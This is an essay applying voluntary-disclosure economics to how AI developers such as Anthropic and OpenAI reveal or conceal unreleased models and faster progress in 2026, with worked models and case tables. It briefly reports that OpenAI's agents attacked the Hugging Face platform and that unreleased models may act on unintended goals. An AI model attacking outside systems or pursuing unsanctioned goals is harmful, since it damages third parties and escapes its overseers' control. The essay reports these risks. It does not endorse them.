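# Incentives for AI developers to disclose or conceal internal capability jumps

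## Internal capability jumps and the ways a developer can report them

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable AI models. Each company trains a model in private, tests it, and then decides whether to sell access to it. Until it does, only the company's staff and anyone they let in know what the model can do. This period became more important in 2026, because developers were using unreleased models to speed up research on the next ones, and Anthropic had one strong model that it planned to keep for its own use.

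An internal capability jump is a marked rise in what a developer's unreleased models can do, or in the speed at which those models improve. A developer has reason to disclose a jump because customers and investors pay for progress, but also reason to conceal it because rivals copy progress and governments may step in. Employees may talk about the jump whatever the company prefers.

### A stronger model and a faster rate

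The definition covers two different events, a stronger model and a faster rate of improvement. Suppose the score of a developer's best internal model has risen by one point a month for years. If next month's model gains six points and later models go back to gaining one, the score stays five points above its old trend. If the monthly gain instead rises to two points and remains at two, the score is only one point above the old trend after the first month, but it is twelve points above after a year and the gap keeps growing.

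Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, is the clearest recent case of a stronger model. In its *System Card* (2026), a report of more than 240 pages on the model's abilities and safety, Anthropic described "a larger jump in capabilities than most previous model releases" and said the gains were above its earlier trend. But it attributed them to causes other than AI speeding up the research, and concluded that it had not reached the point where automation compresses two years of progress into one. It held this conclusion with less confidence than for any earlier model.

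One model isn't enough to show whether the rate of AI progress has changed. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd lists more ordinary explanations for Mythos. The result might be a fluke. Anthropic had been behind on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and may have caught up. Or the company may have used an unusually large amount of computing power on this training run, which brings gains earlier than they would otherwise have come and is hard to repeat.

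Showing that progress has sped up requires dated scores for a series of models, and outsiders haven't seen the most recent ones. In autumn 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated from Anthropic's internal data that the company's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Anthropic's own system card for its Haiku 5.5 model had put the figure at 1.7, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), and METR's was higher because it included unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the newsletter author Zvi Mowshowitz observed that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that there was a single jump at Mythos and no other change of pace. Outsiders can therefore see a stronger model once it goes on sale, but may not see that progress has sped up.

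### Where the gains come from

Developers build a model in two main stages. In pretraining, they adjust it to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of documents. They track progress with log-perplexity, which measures how badly the model predicts text from a test set, so lower is better. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as repairing a faulty program, a checker scores each attempt, and training makes successful behaviour more likely. Both stages give the developer performance measurements well before it has a product. Anthropic saw early signs during training that Mythos Preview would be very strong, and for the first time it held a 24-hour safety review before letting staff use a model widely.

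This staff use is called internal deployment, which *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines as making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it. Outsiders are most concerned about the use of models for AI research, where they write code, run experiments and generate training data for their successors. The resulting speed-up is called AI R&D acceleration. Its extreme case is recursive self-improvement, which The Indian Express describes as a system designing and developing its own successor with no human intervention. Anthropic had not reached recursive self-improvement by October 2026. Its researchers told METR that they used models mainly as assistants.

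### Why a release is no longer a good guide

The public used to learn what AI could do mostly by using it. Developers made money from models by selling access to them, so a developer's best model was also its best product, except during the months of testing before release. Once a model was on sale, anyone could run benchmarks on it, and the developer usually published its own results.

In January 2025 METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* criticised developers for building models in secret and announcing them only at release. Even release did not guarantee that people would notice progress. Transformer's *The unseen acceleration* (2025) pointed out that by the end of that year most progress was in coding agents, which few journalists or policymakers use, while ordinary ChatGPT users hardly noticed an improvement.

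Internal deployment weakens the commercial reason to release a model at all. A model that writes code and runs experiments is valuable to its developer even if it has no customers. Stix and colleagues argued in 2025 that AI researchers are the scarcest and most valuable labour AI companies have, so whichever company automates that labour first can use its lead to get further ahead. They expected developers to reduce outside access for competitive gain, and some systems to be used only inside the company.

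A later case at Anthropic fits part of that forecast. In August 2026 the company disclosed a model codenamed Model 2, which is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. Xataka's *Anthropic ha construido un modelo mejor que Mythos* reported that Anthropic was using both models heavily for software engineering, data generation and long-running agents. It also reported that Anthropic had not run its full set of tests on Model 2 because it did not intend to release the model. So a planned release also prompts a developer to measure a model thoroughly, and a developer that skips the release may have less to disclose even if it wants to be open.

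### Withholding a model and withholding the news

A developer can disclose a model without releasing it to the public. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview but gave access only to partners that maintain important software, and only for defensive security work, because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers by itself. Anthropic's safety policy did not require these limits. Mythos Preview was the first model for which Anthropic published a system card without making the model generally available.

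The company later offered one model in two versions, divided in the same way. According to rud.is (2026), a personal security blog, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have identical weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), but Fable 5 has broader filters that block dangerous requests, and only invited partners can use Mythos 5.

Anthropic described Model 2 in its public August risk report, although Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company did not plan to release it. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) suggested that Anthropic might have held the model back because it had specialised it for internal work, judged it too dangerous, or worried that releasing it would help others move faster.

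The reasons for restricting a model don't automatically justify hiding its existence. If a model is dangerous in users' hands, a developer can restrict it and still tell people that it exists. People without access have some reason to want to know, since thieves can steal an unreleased model, employees can misuse it, and it may act on goals that nobody intended. METR made these points in its 2025 post but did not ask for instant announcements. It compared disclosure to the handling of software flaws, which researchers often report privately before they publish, and it conceded that hiding a model's existence gives some protection against theft. I think this makes a short silence fairly easy to defend, so scrutiny should focus on how long the silence lasts.

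### How long the silences have lasted

The release gap is the time between a capability first existing inside a developer and the public learning of it. The gap ends when the public learns of the capability, which may not be when it is released, so the table below gives the two dates separately. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, training ended in August 2022. The dates for Mythos Preview come from Anthropic's card. The months for Models 2, 3 and 4 come from METR's report of 5 November 2026, as The Indian Express relayed them.

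| Model | Start of the gap | Public learned of it | Release gap | Released since? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | Training finished August 2022 | 14 March 2023 | About 7 months | Yes, the same day |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | First internal use 24 February 2026 | 7 April 2026, after a leak | 6 weeks to the announcement | To selected partners only |
| Model 2 (Anthropic) | Run finished July 2026 | By 14 August 2026 | 2 to 6 weeks | No, as of 5 November 2026 |
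| Model 3 (Anthropic) | Run finished August–September 2026 | By 5 November 2026 | 5 to 14 weeks at most | No, as of 5 November 2026 |
| Model 4 (Anthropic) | Run finished September–October 2026 | By 5 November 2026 | 1 to 9 weeks at most | No, as of 5 November 2026 |

In April 2025, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo guessed that a frontier capability typically exists for roughly three to nine months before its developer announces it. He gave this estimate in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, an AI Futures Project essay against secret development. GPT-4's gap is well within that range. The gaps for Anthropic's 2026 models are shorter, except that Model 3's would just reach three months if its run ended in the first days of August.

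If the delay is measured to general release instead, Model 2 had already waited more than three months by 5 November, with no release expected. News of Anthropic's models has become public faster than Kokotajlo guessed, but some of the models remain unreleased.

This evidence is limited in several ways. The table includes only disclosed models, so it would omit any model a developer kept entirely secret. Four of the five rows come from one company, in a year when that company invited reviewers in. The gaps are also measured from different starting points. A capability usually exists before a training run ends and before staff start using the model, so every gap is somewhat too short. Holding back a finished model is not new either, since METR's list of Anthropic models includes one from 2022 called "Unreleased 2022".

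If a developer improves its models twice as fast as before, a six-week reporting gap leaves out as much progress as a twelve-week gap used to. Thezvi made a similar complaint about Anthropic's August risk report, which covered events only up to 15 July. He thought a one-month lag would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seemed quite long.

### What a developer can disclose, and to whom

A developer can disclose four things about an internal jump:

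- that a model exists
- how capable it is
- how fast its models are improving
- what is causing the improvement

A developer can separately disclose that a model exists, how well it scores, and what caused its gains. Anthropic could say that Model 2 exists and is better than Mythos 5 without publishing any scores, or publish scores without saying which training method produced them. Rivals learn little they can use from knowing that a model exists, and more from knowing what caused its gains.

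The possible audiences for a report of a capability jump are the public, investors, regulators, outside reviewers and rivals. Outside reviewers are independent organisations that get access to a developer's internal models, data or staff to assess them. A developer can brief reviewers, regulators and, while it is still a private company, investors in confidence, but anything it publishes reaches both the public and rivals. Stix and colleagues wanted developers to share documents on a system's abilities and safeguards confidentially with cleared staff and the relevant government agencies before internal use begins.

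Anthropic has already used a version of it. Government organisations were among the outside groups that tested Mythos Preview. The company also published a redacted risk report on that model. It showed the redacted text to its technical staff, and promised to share it with some external reviewers and ask them whether the redactions were appropriate.

The grid below shows who had received what about Anthropic's unreleased models by November 2026.

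| Item | Public (and so investors and rivals) | METR, as outside reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Model 2 in August; Models 3 and 4 by November | All three models |
| Capability | A comparison of Model 2 with Mythos 5, and some scores | Benchmark scores for the internal models, with sample tasks |
| Speed of progress | An estimate of about twice the earlier rate | The same estimate, plus internal data and company analyses |
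| Cause | Mostly the use of AI in research, and no speed-up in the growth of training compute | Data on algorithms, compute and staffing, and about 15 interviews, with a few requests refused |

The bottom two rows show a developer being open about one item and mostly silent about another. Anthropic let METR publish that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, which was unflattering while its chief executive was calling for a slowdown. It then removed most of the evidence about why. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, explained that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". The public learned the general cause, that AI is doing more of the work, but not the mechanism.

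A developer can also disclose more about the same item to some readers than to others. METR read the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, judged that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Anthropic had therefore disclosed that its research was speeding up, but a careful reader of the public version would still have underestimated by how much.

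## What disclosure theory predicts

Since about 1980, economists have studied choices like Anthropic's to publish its rate of progress but withhold most of the reasons. They call this voluntary disclosure, a firm's decision to reveal something it knows when no rule forces it to. They were thinking of apples, company earnings and factory costs, but AI developers face the same kind of decision. The firm knows how good its news is and outsiders don't, and the firm wants outsiders to value it highly without helping its rivals.

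### Unraveling

Under some conditions a firm gains nothing by staying silent. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) illustrates this with a seller of boxed apples. Buyers know that a box holds between 0 and 100 apples and that the seller knows the number. The seller may be vague or say nothing, but can't lie. If the label says "at least six", buyers should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven" and charged more. By the same reasoning, they should conclude that a seller who says nothing has an empty box. The seller expects this and so states the exact number.

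Economists call this result unraveling. Suppose outsiders would value a developer at somewhere from 0 to 1 if they could see its latest internal jump, with every value equally likely. If no developer said anything, outsiders would guess 0.5, so every developer with a value above 0.5 would show its results. Outsiders would then infer that any silent developer's value was below 0.5 and guess 0.25, so developers between 0.25 and 0.5 would show their results too. This continues until only a developer with a value of 0 stays silent.

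Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) reaches the same result with a shorter argument. A salesman has several pieces of data about a product and may report or conceal each one, but can't misreport it. Because he can always report everything, he never chooses a report that leaves the buyer with a lower opinion than the full truth would. A buyer who understands this can't overrate products on average. Since the buyer's estimate is never too low and isn't too high on average, it must be right every time. The buyer arrives at it by assuming the worst about anything the salesman leaves out, which Milgrom called "extreme skepticism".

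Grossman thought the result was fairly obvious where many sellers compete, since good sellers want to distinguish themselves from bad ones. He found it remarkable that it also holds for a monopolist who will never deal with the buyer again. AI developers sell repeatedly to the same customers and have reputations to protect, so in this respect they have more reason to be open than Grossman's monopolist.

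The result depends on three assumptions:

- Outsiders know that the firm has the information.
- Outsiders can check the evidence, and the firm can't lie about it.
- Showing the evidence costs the firm nothing.

It also requires outsiders to agree on which news is good. Grossman asked whether a law compelling disclosure would add anything to a law against lying. If all the assumptions hold, it wouldn't, so a disclosure rule could make a difference only where they fail.

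### A fixed cost of telling

Showing evidence usually has a cost. A proprietary cost is what a firm loses when rivals or other outsiders act on the information it discloses. Robert Verrecchia worked out the effect of such a cost in 1983. His survey of the field, *Essays on Disclosure* (2001), restates the argument with a variable that is equally likely to take any value in a range.

Suppose that disclosure costs every developer the same amount, c. A developer that discloses ends up with v − c, and one that stays silent gets the average value that outsiders expect of silent developers. If developers disclose every jump above some threshold t, outsiders infer that a silent developer's v lies between 0 and t, and they value it at the average, t/2. A developer exactly at the threshold is indifferent between disclosing and staying silent, so t − c = t/2, which gives t = 2c.

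With c = 0.2 the threshold is 0.4. A developer whose jump is worth 0.4 gets 0.2 whether it discloses or stays silent. Developers with more valuable jumps disclose, and the rest stay silent. If c reaches 0.5, nobody discloses. Outsiders know that a silent developer's jump is worth less than 0.4, but this no longer forces the remaining developers to disclose, because each would lose more by paying the disclosure cost than by accepting the low valuation.

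The cost of disclosure can change over time. In *Verrecchia (1983)*, a set of slides on the original paper, Zhu notes that the threshold falls when the proprietary cost falls, which could explain why firms report some news late. For example, a developer might have a jump worth 0.5 that would cost 0.3 to reveal because it points to a training method that rivals lack. The threshold is 0.6, so the developer says nothing. If rivals find the method themselves and the cost drops to 0.2, the threshold drops to 0.4 and the developer announces the jump. This could explain a release gap even at a company that doesn't want to keep the jump secret permanently.

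Outsiders may also draw conclusions from the date of an announcement. *Not Only What But also When* (Guttman, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2012) models a firm that may learn several things over time while investors don't know whether or when it has learned them. In the model, investors interpret later disclosures more favourably, so a firm can have a reason to wait even when rivals can't use the news.

At c = 0.2, a developer discloses 60 percent of the time and loses 0.12 on average. If it had promised in advance never to disclose, outsiders would have valued it at 0.5 on average and it would have lost nothing. Verrecchia notes that firms often do better when they commit to one policy beforehand than when they decide case by case. A promise never to disclose is hard to keep, because a developer that gets an excellent result will want to announce it.

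The fixed-cost model gives no reason to fear that a developer is hiding something enormous. The jumps it hides are the small ones.

### When there may be nothing to show

Managers withhold some information even though it would not help a rival. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) examines why, using annual earnings forecasts as its example. Outsiders may not know whether a manager has any information, so they can't tell whether a silent manager is hiding bad news or has no news.

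Let p be the probability that a developer has evidence to show, and let disclosure be free. Two groups now stay silent. Developers without evidence make up a share 1 − p of the total, and their jumps are worth 0.5 on average. Developers with evidence of a jump below the threshold make up a share pt, and theirs are worth t/2 on average. Outsiders value silence at the weighted average of the two groups:

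[(1 − p)/2 + pt²/2] / [(1 − p) + pt]

Since disclosure is free, a developer at the threshold is indifferent when this average equals t. Multiplying out gives pt² + 2(1 − p)t − (1 − p) = 0, whose positive solution is t = [√(1 − p) − (1 − p)]/p. With p = 0.5, t = √2 − 1, or about 0.41.

| Probability that the developer has evidence | Threshold for disclosure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.24 |
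| 0.5 | 0.41 |
| 0.1 | 0.49 |

A little doubt is enough to stop the unraveling, as the table shows. If outsiders think there is a 10 percent chance that a developer has nothing to report, a developer with evidence can hide any jump in the bottom quarter of the range.

A developer can also influence whether the evidence exists. Anthropic saved effort by not running its full set of tests on Model 2, but as a result it could also truthfully say it had no scores on some tests. Verrecchia's survey covers models in which the manager decides whether to learn the information at all, and in some of them the firm does best by committing never to find out.

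### When the cost grows with the jump

Revealing a large jump probably hurts a developer more than revealing a small one, since rivals have more to copy and governments have more reason to act. *Voluntary Disclosure when Private Information and Proprietary Costs are Jointly Determined* (Verrecchia, Kim and Taylor, 2020) presents a model in which the amount a firm knows and the cost of revealing it rise together, whereas classical models treat the two as separate.

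A disclosure cost that rises with the value v of a result doesn't always lead a developer to hide its best results. If the cost is a fixed fraction of v, less than a half, the threshold falls to zero and the developer discloses everything. In a more realistic case from Verrecchia's survey, a rival learns of strong demand from the disclosure, expands production and takes revenue from the firm. The firm loses more when the news is better, yet it still discloses everything over the main range of the model, because silence would look like bad news to both investors and the rival. A developer hides its largest jump only if the cost rises faster than the value.

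In an invented example with that property, small, medium and large jumps are equally likely. The numbers could be billions of dollars of company value.

| Jump | Value if outsiders see it | Cost of disclosing | Left after disclosing | Choice if outsiders value silence at 40 | Choice if outsiders value silence at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 10 | 0 | 10 | Silent | Silent |
| Medium | 50 | 5 | 45 | Discloses | Discloses |
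| Large | 70 | 40 | 30 | Silent | Discloses |

Suppose outsiders value a silent developer at 40. A developer with a medium jump discloses, because 45 is more than 40. Developers with small and large jumps stay silent. The average value of a silent developer is then (10 + 70)/2 = 40, which matches the outsiders' valuation.

Now suppose outsiders value silence at 10. A developer with a large jump discloses because it gets 30 instead of 10, and one with a medium jump also discloses. A developer with a small jump gets 10 either way, and we can assume it stays silent. Only developers with small jumps are then silent, so the outsiders' valuation is again correct.

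Both outcomes are equilibria, in which each side does the best it can given the other's behaviour and nobody's beliefs turn out to be mistaken. In a third equilibrium, a developer with a large jump stays silent half the time and outsiders value silence at 30, but a slight change in outsiders' opinion would push the outcome to one of the other two. The jump, its value and its cost are the same in all three, so whether the developer discloses the largest jump depends on what outsiders infer from silence.

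Developers would prefer the outcome with more secrecy. Before a developer knows which jump it will get, its expected payoff is 41.7 if outsiders value a silent developer at 40, and 28.3 if they value it at 10. The whole difference comes from what developers lose by revealing large jumps.

Suspicion makes it easier for an AI developer to keep a powerful model secret, because silence is worth more when outsiders suspect that a quiet company has one. In Grossman's apple story, suspicion has the opposite effect because the buyer assumes the box is empty, which forces the seller to speak. Many people who follow the field already assume, as Kokotajlo does, that the companies have better models than the ones on sale. That probably puts real developers closer to the case where silence is worth 40.

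Investors can accept this because 40 is the correct price on average. It is unacceptable to a government worried about the most capable systems, because a silent developer in that case has a 50 percent chance of having the largest jump and otherwise has almost nothing.

### Investors and rivals listening at once

The invented example takes the cost as given. Two papers from 1990 derive it from how an opponent reacts to the same announcement that investors hear. In *Financial disclosure policy in an entry game* (Darrough and Stoughton, 1990), a firm already in a market knows something about how profitable that market is. Good news would raise its share price but might attract a new competitor, while bad news would keep the competitor out but lower the share price.

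Wagenhofer (1990), in *Voluntary disclosure with a strategic opponent*, studied a firm that wants a high share price but has an opponent who will harm it if the news looks good enough. The opponent could be a rival or a regulator. Full disclosure is always one possible outcome of his model. Partial disclosure, in which the firm withholds both the best and the worst news, may be another.

Another example with invented numbers shows how this happens. Let v again be equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1. Suppose the opponent acts whenever it estimates v at 0.8 or more, and the action reduces the developer's payoff by 0.6. In one equilibrium, the developer stays silent below about 0.43, discloses between 0.43 and 0.8, and stays silent above 0.8. Outsiders value a silent developer's jump at 0.43, the average over the two silent ranges. A developer with a jump worth 0.9 stays silent because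 it would get only 0.3 by disclosing. The opponent doesn't act on silence because its average estimate is well below 0.8, although almost a third of silent developers have jumps worth more than that. But if outsiders took silence to mean zero, every developer would disclose and the opponent would act on all the large jumps.

Laboratory evidence gives some support to the idea that firms disclose selectively. *Voluntary Disclosure Under Imperfect Competition*, an Atlanta Fed working paper, reports two experiments in which participants acted as managers and decided what to reveal to a competitor. When the information concerned a production cost that both firms shared, participants disclosed bad news more often than good news, as a firm should if it wants its rival to produce less. These experiments are weak evidence about AI companies, whose managers have far more at stake and can talk to their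 rivals' employees.

Theorists disagree on whether stronger competition makes firms more open. Verrecchia contrasts Darrough and Stoughton's result, in which a greater threat of entry encourages disclosure, with his own model, in which firms already compete and more competition reduces disclosure. When entry is likely, a firm with poor prospects has a reason to disclose them to deter the competitor. Silence then suggests good prospects, so firms that have them gain less by staying silent.

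The best disclosure policy also depends on the kind of information. *Disclosure Policy and Competition* (Darrough, 1993) compares firms that compete by choosing how much to produce with firms that compete on price. As Verrecchia summarises the results, firms that choose quantities do best by committing in advance to hide what they know about demand and share what they know about their costs, while firms that compete on price do best by committing to share demand information and hide cost information. When firms choose quantities, a rival that learns demand is strong will produce more, whereas a rival that learns a firm's costs are low will expect that firm to produce more and will cut back its own output.

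An AI capability jump is both kinds of news, because it suggests that customers will pay for better models and lowers the developer's cost of research. I don't think anyone could use these results to predict what a particular AI company will do, and Verrecchia himself lists sensitivity to assumptions among the main weaknesses of the literature.

### Showing part of the evidence

So far this section has assumed that a developer shows either everything or nothing. In practice it can reveal a score and keep the method secret. *Innovation and Communication* (Bhattacharya and Ritter, 1983) models a firm that wants to prove it has something valuable but can do so only through channels that also give its competitors useful information. In an earlier version, outlined in Bhattacharya and Ritter (1980), the firm is issuing new shares to pay for an investment. Investors will pay more for the shares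 if they know how good the investment is, but anything that convinces them makes the investment less valuable.

A firm that wants to prove its strength to investors while giving rivals as little as possible discloses some of what it knows. Suppose a strong developer has ten useful research findings and a weak one has four, and investors know that every developer is one or the other. The strong developer can publish five, the fewest that would distinguish it from the weak one. Investors then know it is strong, and rivals still don't have the other five findings. This invented example shows how a company can be candid about its general position while saying little about its methods.

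A developer may even want rivals to see part of the evidence. *The Effects of Disclosure Regulation of an Innovative Firm*, a CESifo working paper, studies a firm that has found a cheaper way to make its product. Disclosure discourages the firm's competitor by revealing that the firm is efficient, but also encourages it by letting it copy some of the knowledge. Race models extend this idea to a leader that publishes early results to make a follower give up.

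A seller who chooses which results to disclose can pick the flattering ones. Milgrom considered a buyer who can take in only a few of the seller's many pieces of data, and found an equilibrium in which the seller reports the most favourable ones. A sensible buyer allows for this by assuming that the omitted results are no better than the worst one reported. AI developers can choose from dozens of benchmarks, so a reader who sees five excellent scores in an announcement should make the same allowance, although this requires knowing roughly how many tests the developer ran.

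### Claims that outsiders can't check

All of the results above assume that a firm can stay silent but can't lie. Grossman used the example of a doctor to show the limits of this assumption. A patient can check which medical school the doctor attended, but no one can verify his claim to be "the best ulcer doctor in the world", because he hasn't said what "best" means. A patient might need four years of medical training to understand his actual contribution to ulcer research.

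Dye (1986), in *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures*, defended the assumption that managers of ordinary companies can support what they disclose. Managers learn about their firms by reading and drafting budgets, so they could produce those documents as evidence. An AI company has similar records, such as evaluation logs and accounts of how much computing power each project used. Someone would still have to examine them, which outside reviewers could do.

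Economists call a claim that nobody can check cheap talk. Verrecchia presents a version based on work by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel. A firm knows a value v, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. It can say anything about v, true or false, and wants the listener to believe that v is a little higher than it is. Listeners ignore precise claims because the firm would exaggerate them, but they can believe a vague one. If the firm wants the listener's estimate to be 0.1 too high, the most it can credibly convey is whether v is above or below 0.3. The listener then estimates 0.65 if it is above and 0.15 if it is below. A firm whose v is exactly 0.3 wants an estimate of 0.4, which is halfway between the two, so it has no reason to prefer either message. If the firm wants the estimate to be too high by 0.25 or more, no message carries any information.

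A company that announces "significant progress" in its research may therefore be giving people some information, though imprecise. The more it stands to gain from being believed, the less they should infer from the announcement.

### How well AI developers fit the assumptions

Outsiders can be fairly sure that a leading developer has a newer model than the one on sale. In Dye's theory, this means that p, the probability that the company has something to disclose, is close to 1, so staying quiet about a stronger model does little to hide it. An acceleration in progress is harder for outsiders to detect, and the developer may be unsure of it too, as Anthropic was with Mythos Preview. Developers are therefore under less pressure to disclose an acceleration than a single strong model.

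Outsiders' ability to check a developer's claims depends heavily on release. Grossman's diamond seller can guarantee a stone's weight because the buyer will eventually weigh it. Customers can likewise test an AI model once it goes on sale, but the public cannot test a model that a developer keeps for internal use. Claims about acceleration are also hard to check because they depend on which models one counts, as the difference between Anthropic's estimate and METR's showed.

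A developer loses little by revealing that a model exists but a lot by revealing what caused its gains. The theory therefore predicts that developers will announce the model and hide the cause, which is roughly what Anthropic did in 2026. This fits the theory but is a weak test of it, since we only see the developers that disclosed something.

Of the theory's assumptions, the least realistic for AI is that everyone agrees on what counts as good news. Investors may welcome a very large capability jump that officials see as a reason to intervene, so disclosure could become sharply more harmful to the developer for the largest jumps. This condition led to silence about the largest jump in both invented examples, and it is more plausible for AI than for most industries.

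Finally, most of these models assume that managers want to raise the firm's current market value. Verrecchia calls this the "thorniest problem" with the early work. A developer that needs to raise money soon cares about its valuation today. But a developer that has enough money to wait, and expects its secret AI models to make it far richer later, gains nothing from a higher valuation now and suffers all the harm of disclosing. It would stay silent even if outsiders took its silence to mean that it had achieved nothing.

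## Investors, recruits and customers

AI companies spend much of what they raise on computing power, so investors' opinion of a developer's models affects how many chips it can rent for the next ones. A developer with enough cash for several years could ignore its valuation and stay quiet about a capability jump, but Anthropic was not in that position when it first sold shares to the public in November 2026. It raised a record $81 billion, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026), although Freedom Bunker, a site that reposts news and commentary, put the total at $94 billion.

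### Cheaper money

Suppose a developer needs $30 billion for computing contracts. If investors think the company is worth $300 billion before the investment, they will want 30/330 of it, or 9.1 percent. If news of an internal jump persuades them it is worth $600 billion, they will accept 30/630, or 4.8 percent. The existing owners keep an extra 4.3 percent of the company, worth about $27 billion at the higher valuation. Lenders respond similarly. On a $50 billion loan, one percentage point off the interest rate saves $500 million a year.

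The developer gets this benefit only if investors believe the news before they invest. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude late on Sunday 15 November. The company's shares began trading on Thursday, and he announced the proof on Friday. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that he seemed to have waited for the share launch, and that Anthropic took no part in the announcement. The result therefore did not raise the price at which the company sold its shares.

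The announcement didn't obviously help the shares afterwards either. Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math's Most Famous Problem?* (2026) reported that they were sliding toward their $83 offering price on Friday morning. This is a poor test of how investors value a capability jump, because no outside mathematician had yet confirmed the proof and newly listed shares move for many reasons.

### What staff would give up for better models

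Researchers have their own reason to care about unreleased models, since they would get to use them. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reports that more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates described internal models far more powerful than the ones on sale.

The best evidence on how much researchers value this access comes from two surveys at OpenAI. The company asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The median answer was 30 percent of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40 percent of its headcount. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reported that in the other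 survey, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career human engineer assisted by a 2024 model.

Few universities could offer researchers comparable tools. In October, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at the company's list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. A tenth of researchers used at least $23,000 worth a day.

The surveys show that staff would hate to lose their agents, but not that anyone took a job to get them. The questions were hypothetical, OpenAI published the answers itself, and customers can buy some frontier coding agents. Still, a secret model can attract recruits only if they hear about it, so a developer competing for staff has reason to reveal that the model exists and roughly how good it is, but not how it was trained.

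News of a dangerous model could also put recruits off. The only figures on this concern safety work. In its November report, *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI said the effort its staff documented on safety and alignment rose by 77 percent between January and September 2026. It attributed the rise to new hires and to existing researchers who changed subject, and said growth picked up after its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July. The bad publicity evidently didn't stop people from joining to work on safety, though OpenAI may have lost other candidates.

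### Results without the model

A developer can demonstrate a model's strength by publishing something the model produced. Mathematical proofs suit this well. A proof may take decades to find, but a computer can check it if someone writes it in Lean, a programming language for formal proofs. The proof also gives rivals little idea of how the developer trained the model, so publishing it has a low "proprietary cost", in the terms of disclosure theory.

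OpenAI has repeatedly publicized its models' mathematical results. In 2025 it announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The blog post *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* noted that the company gave few details. In February 2026 OpenAI published an internal model's attempts at a set of research problems in *Our First Proof submissions*. In August it published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, called the ten results a "flex" and pointed out that OpenAI hadn't disclosed how many problems its model had failed to solve.

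The largest release came on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, sorted into 372 groups of related results. This time it disclosed how many problems it had posed, about 4,000. If each group came from a different problem, roughly one in eleven problems led to published work. OpenAI also reported that an average result took as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which customers can buy.

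Outsiders have only partly checked this collection. About 42 percent of the main results have a Lean version, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*. That title counts 719 papers rather than 722 because OpenAI withdrew three the day after the release, when someone found a sign error. OpenAI also revised 14 others. A panel of mathematicians that advised on the release said the batch solved "hundreds" of open questions, but IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reported that the panel had not endorsed the findings.

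Some of the papers are also hard to read. 24tv.ua's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки* relays an article in which Melissa Lee described a senior colleague who said he would immediately reject one of them if a journal sent it to him. A proof that is hard to read may still be correct, but it takes longer to confirm.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, had gone unproven since 1859, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a solution. Alpöge released his proof as 17 million lines of Lean code, far too many for a person to read.

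Volunteers checked it within a day. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four tests:

- Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics.
- Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same proof file.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem in the file was exactly the Mathlib statement.
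- Several proof-checking programs, some by third parties and in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

Researchers at Anthropic then used Claude to cut the code to about 76,000 lines. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo finished checking the shortened version on 26 November and found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026). His explanation for mathematicians had reached 265 pages and was still incomplete.

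By early December the Clay Institute had not decided whether to award the prize. According to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Oxford mathematician James Maynard said that no human yet fully understood the proof. Few people now doubt that the theorem is true, but it is still unclear what the proof means and whether the prize rules cover it.

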